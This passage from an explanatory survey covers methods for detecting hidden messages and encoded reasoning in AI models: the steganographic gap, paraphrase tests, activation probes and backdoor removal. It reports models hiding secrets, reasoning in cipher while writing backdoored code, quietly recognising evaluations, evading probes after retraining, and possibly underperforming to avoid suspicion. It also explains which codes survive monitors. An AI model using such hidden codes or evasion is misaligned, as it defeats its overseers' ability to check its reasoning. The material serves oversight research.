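At the stricter setting, which raised few false alarms, the detector did no better than chance on the shortest messages. The more sensitive setting caught most of them but also flagged a third of the clean replies. If hidden messages were as rare as in the earlier base-rate example, these false alarms would far outnumber the genuine ones. The stricter setting's false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since one error in 104 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

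The detector's overall score looks better than these figures. Its F1, which combines the share of messages caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.89 out of a possible 1. Flagging every test reply would have scored 0.86, because three quarters of them contained messages. Dimgba and Williams had also trained the detector on examples of the same hiding methods, so an overseer who doesn't know a sender's method would probably do worse.

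Some tests deliberately use a weak monitor. In *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), two copies of a model tried to coordinate through descriptions of words while a small model looked for explicit signals. This monitor was not told to look for subtle signals, and the paper warns that one that was might still catch what it missed. A high success rate against such a monitor is therefore weak evidence that the message was well hidden.

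Detectors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. Good evidence of this comes from an easier task, telling a model's writing from a person's. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) tested classifiers on models and kinds of text that were both absent from their training data. The average F1 ranged from 43% to 81% depending on the kind of text, and random guessing between two equally common classes gives about 50%. A detector looking for a hidden message often has to separate two texts by the same model, so it can't rely on the differences between human and machine style.

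### No agreed sample of innocent reasoning

To measure false alarms, an observer needs text known to contain nothing hidden. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) had such a sample, because British and Swedish parliamentary texts from 2021 and early 2022 predate modern public chatbots. The study's detector wrongly flagged only one full-length text from each country in that period.

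Written reasoning has no equivalent period. Anwar and colleagues argued that anyone who assembles a sample of innocent reasoning must already be able to recognize it. Researchers also disagree about what a model's reasoning looks like when nobody has pushed it towards a particular style. In the discussion of *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, some argued that most models reason in fairly normal English and that the odd cases come from flawed training. Others replied that the readable models may owe their style to training that rewarded readable reasoning.

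If the second group is right, readable reasoning is a poor baseline for innocent text, since training may have made it look better without changing what the model is doing. Some methods in the next section, such as measuring the steganographic gap, paraphrasing the text or probing the model's internal activity, rely less on such a baseline.

### The strange wording in o3's reasoning

OpenAI's model o3 often used words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" in its reasoning where they made little sense, sometimes many times in a row. According to a participant in a LessWrong discussion, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times more often than in ordinary web text. A test with web text as its null model would reject o3's reasoning immediately, but web text is a poor null model for reasoning.

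*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of strange wording in a model's chain of thought. The model might have developed a more efficient language, for example, or it might be hiding its thoughts deliberately. Its wording might have drifted because nothing kept it close to normal English. The words might also be useless leftovers from training. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt slightly more likely next time, so if a model happens to repeat a word just after some good reasoning, training can reinforce the repetition too.

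One participant who had worked on the study of o3's reasoning said the repeated words came almost entirely from later safety training. Before that stage, the participant said, the reasoning looked more like private notes in which familiar words gradually changed meaning. Others accepted this but still found o3's earlier reasoning much harder to read than that of other companies' models.

Gradual changes in a model's word use may matter more to an overseer than repeated words. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that during training o3 increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to whoever or whatever might be checking or grading its work. Finding these words took extensive manual review because they look unremarkable. A comparison with web text had picked out the most statistically unusual words, such as "illusions"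 and "overshadows", but these were less informative because they appeared in reasoning that had broken down.

There is some evidence against deliberate hiding. *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Bronson Schoen of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that the odd vocabulary grew faster on ordinary tests of ability than on tests of good behaviour, where a code for concealing misconduct would be more useful. The words also never settled into fixed meanings, which would make them a poor code for another reader, though the same model might still be able to use them by drawing on the context in which it wrote them.

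A model that encoded its reasoning on purpose would also need some control over what it writes while thinking. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' lack of this control as reassuring. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that newer models are better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows, which weakens that reassurance.

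Removing the odd words is one way to test the possible explanations. 1a3orn expects performance to fall a great deal if the model was using the words to reason, and hardly at all if they were leftovers.

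## Testing effects and internal activity instead of text

Removing o3's odd words would test what the text does instead of how it looks. Such a test can work even against perfect hiding, which no examination of the text alone can detect. An observer who can run the model may also be able to examine its internal activity, the numbers it calculates as it reads and writes. Even if neither approach finds hidden content, an observer can sometimes remove it.

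### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues reason that hidden content must help someone, because otherwise no one would have a reason to hide it. The prisoners want to escape, and encoded reasoning is useful to a model only if it improves the model's results. An observer who can't read the hidden content may still be able to measure how much it helps.

The measurement compares two models, a receiver and a sentinel. The receiver may be able to decode the text. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't have the code. When a model encodes reasoning for its own use, it is both the writer and the receiver.

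The observer chooses a task with known answers, such as a set of mathematics problems, and has each model attempt it with and without the text. The text's usable information for a model is the improvement in the model's score:

I = score with the text − score without it

A French text may be full of facts, but it has no usable information for a model that reads only English. The steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus the sentinel's:

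Δ = Iᵣ − Iₛ

Dividing the gap by Iᵣ gives the normalized gap:

Δ / Iᵣ = 1 − Iₛ / Iᵣ

The normalized gap is 0 if the text helps both models equally and 1 if it helps the receiver but not the sentinel.

To test the measure, Anwar and colleagues used a task in which a model must track a coin through a series of flips. They trained three versions of a model. The plain version reasoned in ordinary words. The two-word version wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The four-word version wrote either "Sun" or "East" for heads and either "Moon" or "West" for tails.

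The four-word version's own reasoning raised its accuracy by 0.52, or 52 percentage points. The same reasoning raised the two-word version's accuracy by 0.37. The gap is therefore 0.15, and the normalized gap is

1 − 0.37 / 0.52 = 0.29

so about 29% of the benefit was out of the sentinel's reach. Other pairs gave different results:

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four-word | Plain | 0.92 |
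| Two-word | Plain | 0.70 |
| Four-word | Two-word | 0.29 |
| Plain | Plain | 0.01 |

The gap can differ even when the number of unfamiliar codewords is the same. A plain sentinel reading the two-word version's reasoning lacks "Sun" and "Moon", and the gap is 0.70. A two-word sentinel reading the four-word version's reasoning lacks "East" and "West", and the gap is 0.29. A sentinel that has half the code can probably use it to work out some of the rest.

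Extra reasoning time also helps. When Anwar and colleagues made sentinels reason for longer about the two-word version's text, the gap shrank, and the sentinels more often worked out explicitly that "Sun" meant heads. The extra computation partly made up for the missing key, though it would not do so against a strong cipher.

In a more realistic experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it wrote programs containing a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret input triggers. The receiver and the sentinel both had to recover the secret input from the reasoning. The gap between them grew as GPT-4.1 was trained more on the cipher. It was smaller when the sentinel was an ordinary GPT-4.1 than when it was a version of the more advanced GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a sentinel from the receiver's own family may be able to decode part of the cipher,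 although stricter guardrails in the newer models could also explain the difference.

### Choosing the task

The same text can have a large gap on one task and none on another. Anwar and colleagues scrambled some reasoning with Rot13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet but leaves digits alone. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to predict the answer to a mathematics problem, because the sentinel could still read the numbers. But when the sentinel had to decide whether the text mentioned an evaluation, the gap rose sharply as they scrambled more words. An observer who had tested only the mathematics would have missed this increase. Anwar and colleagues recommend using a set of tasks, each based on a particular harm the observer wants to prevent.

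The gap also does not capture codes that anyone can read. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then decided each one from its own summary. The training data favoured Welsh applicants over English ones, and training penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to write positive summaries for Welsh applicants and negative ones for English applicants.

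Neither the trained model nor an untrained sentinel could use the summaries to identify an applicant's nationality, so the gap on that task was zero. When predicting the loan decision, both reached 88% accuracy with the summaries, but the normalized gap was −1 because the sentinel started from a lower accuracy. The summaries raised the trained model's accuracy by 0.11, so a normalized gap of −1 means that they raised the sentinel's by about 0.22.

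The summaries contain no steganography by this definition, because any capable reader can detect their tone. But they still gave the model a way to discriminate by nationality without mentioning it, so an overseer who wants to catch that kind of bias needs a different test.

### When the sentinel is weaker

Weak overseers face a serious difficulty because a sentinel with a lower starting score can gain more from the readable parts of a text. When Anwar and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model as the receiver and a 3-billion-parameter model as the sentinel, the gap was negative at low levels of scrambling, meaning the text helped the smaller model more, even though some of the words it saw were in code.

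Suppose a strong model answers 80% of questions correctly without a text and 90% with it, and that the whole improvement comes from a hidden hint. A weak sentinel can't read the hint, but the open parts of the text raise its score from 40% to 70%. The gap, which is the strong model's gain minus the sentinel's, is 10 − 30 = −20 percentage points, so the observer sees no sign of the hint.

A weak sentinel can also cause false alarms. If the reasoning hides nothing but is too advanced for the sentinel to follow, it helps only the receiver, which produces a positive gap. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that either deliberate hiding or a difference in ability can cause a positive gap. They suggest using several sentinels, since a gap that persists with more capable ones is stronger evidence of hiding. But this check is limited when the overseer's best trusted model is much weaker than the receiver.

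The result also depends on getting the best performance out of both models. The gap looks too large if the sentinel is badly prompted and too small if the receiver deliberately does badly. To avoid suspicion, though, the receiver would have to match the sentinel's improvement, which is harder if the observer keeps the sentinel's identity secret or uses several sentinels.

### What the method needs

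Anwar and colleagues give three conditions for using the method:

1. The observer can intercept the text and show it to the receiver and the sentinel separately.
2. The observer can see how each model responds in a controlled setting, where a harmful response does no damage.
3. The hidden content affects the receiver's behaviour during the test. A message that tells an agent to act next year would have no effect in time.

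Written reasoning usually meets these conditions. The method also requires access to the receiver, which overseers of AI systems often have but other observers rarely do. A prison warden would need Bob to take part in the test, and an astronomer would need the civilisation the signal was meant for.

An observer who has the receiver has a considerable advantage. Under the square-root law described earlier, a short message in a long text leaves almost no statistical evidence. But the steganographic gap depends on how useful the message is rather than its length, so a single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it decides the answer.

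### The paraphrase test

One test that needs no sentinel is to rewrite a model's scratchpad, the text in which it reasons before it answers, in a standard style. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) applied this test to an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model could store a bit in its scratchpad by choosing between a bulleted and a numbered list, then use that bit later. Rewriting should destroy such a code while preserving the visible argument.

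The test had four steps:

1. Collect 10,000 scratchpads that led to correct answers on mathematics problems.
2. Have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them.
3. Train one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original scratchpads and another on the paraphrases.
4. Compare how accurately the two copies solve problems from MATH, a standard set of mathematics questions.

The two copies were almost equally accurate, differing by about 1.4 percentage points. In the discussion below the post, Roger used this difference to estimate how much encoded reasoning could matter. If paraphrasing had broken at least a fifth of any hidden code, encoded reasoning could account for at most five times the difference, or about 7 of the more than 50 points that reasoning as a whole added to accuracy. Roger called the estimate a rough sketch, and said that a difference of about 5 points in a future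 model would be very concerning. By the same arithmetic, encoded reasoning could then account for 25 points, up to half of the benefit.

Roger also trained a model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. It performed poorly, so the scratchpad's benefit does not come merely from having more text to compute in.

According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated the test on that model. Training on the original scratchpads and training on the paraphrased ones again gave nearly identical accuracy on mathematics, about 86.4%.

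#### Why either result can mislead

Equal accuracy does not prove that the scratchpads contained no code. If a paraphraser consistently swapped numbered and bulleted lists, a code based on list style would survive in a new form. A code based on meaning, such as which of two examples comes first, could also survive rewording. Roger tried to limit the problem by asking for a standard style and letting the paraphraser vary its wording at random.

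Anwar and colleagues point out another possibility, that the original model used a code the base model failed to learn from its training examples. The copy trained on the original scratchpads would then not benefit from the code, so paraphrasing would make no difference.

A drop in accuracy would be ambiguous too, because paraphrasing can damage legitimate reasoning. In one of Roger's examples, the model correctly found that csc 330° is −2 and then wrote that it would double-check, but the paraphrase declared "This is wrong" before the check. An unusual style can also be harder for the base model to learn. When Roger randomly removed 20% of the words before training a weaker base model, accuracy fell sharply, by about the same amount for original and paraphrased scratchpads.

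The scratchpads were about mathematics, and the model had plenty of room to write, so it had little need for a compact code. The results are weaker evidence about tasks where a model has something to hide or must keep its reasoning short.

### Reading internal activity

Both tests can detect only reasoning that passes through the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's interpretability team expects reading outputs to become less effective as models do more of their thinking internally. This makes tools that examine internal activity more urgent.

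#### Probes for a known secret

A probe is a small statistical model built to recover particular information from a larger model's internal activity. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, tested probes on language models that leak secrets. They imagined a bank that runs an openly available model on its own computers to keep its data private. In their scenario, someone has trained the model to take details from its prompts and hide them in text that the bank later publishes.

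The researchers trained five such models. They divided each model's vocabulary into two groups of tokens, one for 0 and one for 1, so a 32-token reply could carry a 32-bit secret, or four keyboard characters. The models encoded about 97% of the bits correctly, and between 38% and 62% of replies contained the whole secret without an error.

To look for the leak, they gave each model prompts with known secrets and recorded its internal activity at several layers, the successive stages of its calculation. They trained a probe to reconstruct a representation of the secret from this activity, then tested it on new examples. The unmodified model also reads the secret in its prompt, so its activity may contain some trace of the secret too. The trace is usually much easier to extract from a model that is encoding the secret, especially in the later layers.

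They used two kinds of probe, a linear one and a small neural network:

| Model | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Flagged | Flagged |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Flagged | Missed |
| Ministral-8B | Flagged | Flagged |
| Qwen3-14B | Missed | Flagged |
| Phi-4-14B | Flagged | Flagged |

Each probe missed one model, but together they flagged all five. To limit false alarms, Westphal and colleagues flagged a model only if the secret was easier to extract from it than from the unmodified model at every layer they examined. They set the thresholds by running the probes repeatedly on the unmodified models, which doesn't show how often the probes would flag a model retrained for a harmless purpose.

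The method requires access to the model's internal activity, a copy of the model from before anyone tampered with it, and many prompts whose secrets are known. Someone who suspects a leak but doesn't know what kind of information is leaking has nothing to train the probe on. Westphal and colleagues also found that further training could make all five models evade both probes, and that a restricted set of test prompts made them detectable again.

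#### Turning activity into text

An observer can use natural language autoencoders without knowing what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together, one to turn a piece of the original model's internal activity into a written description and the other to reconstruct the activity from that description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain.

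Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions revealed that the model had sometimes recognised an evaluation without saying so, which an observer with only the text would have missed.

However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions that people can understand or trust. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, which would bring back the problem the tool is meant to solve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training, and they used independent methods to check the audit's findings.

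According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

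### Paraphrasing as a remedy

An overseer can act like the active warden described earlier and paraphrase each paragraph of a model's reasoning before the model continues. The model then sees only the paraphrases, so it can't use a code that depends on its original wording.

This can make the model less accurate. In an exploratory experiment, Roger found that asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks reduced its accuracy on MATH by 7%, even before any paraphrasing. Practice with the new format might recover some of that loss.

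Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to paraphrase text so that it revealed the hidden content instead of deleting it. They rewarded the model for reducing the steganographic gap and penalized it whenever its paraphrase changed the receiver's answer. Deleting the coded words would have reduced the gap but also changed the answers, so the model had to put their meaning into words that the sentinel could use. It nearly eliminated the gap for the four-word code, while a paraphraser trained only to preserve the answers did not. But the first paraphraser was trained on that code, so the experiment does not show that it could translate an unfamiliar one.

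Paraphrasing is not guaranteed to remove every hidden code, because codes based on meaning can survive it. The overseer must also trust the paraphraser, since the dolphin experiment described earlier showed that a model's paraphrases can pass on the model's own traits.

### Removing backdoors without finding them

For some simpler prediction models, there is a mathematical proof that backdoors can be removed. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a model to pick out fraudulent returns. The model is accurate on average, but its maker has included a backdoor, so a small change to how an address is written makes it approve any return. Earlier work by Goldwasser and others showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant backdoors that no efficient observer can detect.

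Goldwasser and colleagues compare their defence to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there are none. Their starting point is an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate

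(x + u) + (y − u)

With n = 10, x = 3, y = 4 and u = 8, the program calculates 3 + 8 = 1, then 4 − 8 = 6, and finally 1 + 6 = 7, which is the correct sum. All three steps are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats the calculation with 101 different values of u and takes the most common answer, that answer will be right at least 99% of the time, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

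#### How it works for a linear rule

The same idea works against a deliberate backdoor if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. Suppose they are close to a linear rule, in which each of n input numbers has a fixed weight. An attacker has chosen an input x* and made the model give a false answer there. The defender uses the model's answers elsewhere to work out what the answer at x* should be:

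1. Choose a random point x from the whole range of possible inputs.
2. Choose a second point x′ on the line from x* through x.
3. Ask the model for its answers at x and x′, and extend the straight line through them back to x*.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median result.

The defender chooses x′ so that it too is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. The model is accurate at most points, so both answers are then probably good. Testing points close to x* would not work, because the attacker could corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably lowering the model's average accuracy.

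This method needs no labelled examples, and the number of questions the defender must ask doesn't depend on n. Learning the rule from scratch would take at least on the order of n examples. But the method loses precision. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all the volume lies far from any given point, so x and x′ tend to be far from x* and close to each other. A small error at either point tilts the line, which causes a large error at x*.

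If the model's error is no more than δ/(20n) for most points, where n is the number of inputs, the proof guarantees that the answer's error is at most δ, except with negligible probability. With 100 inputs and a model that is usually accurate to within 0.001, the guaranteed bound is 2, which is 2,000 times larger. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that margin.

An improved version works if the true answers contain only ordinary random noise. The error then grows more slowly than n, and the attacker can't push the average answer in either direction.

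#### What the proof guarantees

The proof guarantees that the result will be essentially the same as the output of a clean model that the attacker had no influence over, but not that every answer is true. How close the two outputs are depends on the method. For the linear rule, they are within the margin δ.

The guarantee is stronger for models with yes-or-no inputs when the correct answers depend on a limited number of strong patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. An attacker can't remove these patterns from the model without making it inaccurate. The defender finds them by querying the model, remeasures their strength on trusted examples, and builds a new model from the results. The total variation distance between the new model's distribution and that of a clean one is negligible, so even an observer with unlimited computing power would have almost no advantage in telling them apart.

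All these methods treat the supplied model as a black box, so the defender needs only its answers, not its internal activity. The methods require the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of random examples. They also require the correct answers to follow the assumed pattern, which the defender usually has to take on trust. If the answers don't follow it, the guarantee no longer holds.

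The error can grow quickly as patterns get more complicated. For a polynomial of degree d in n inputs, it can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)ᵈ. With 100 inputs and a degree of 3, that factor is about 700 million, ignoring constant factors.

Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually protect real systems. An overseer would first need a rule for working out the answer to a chosen question from the answers to random ones before using the same approach on a language model's free text.
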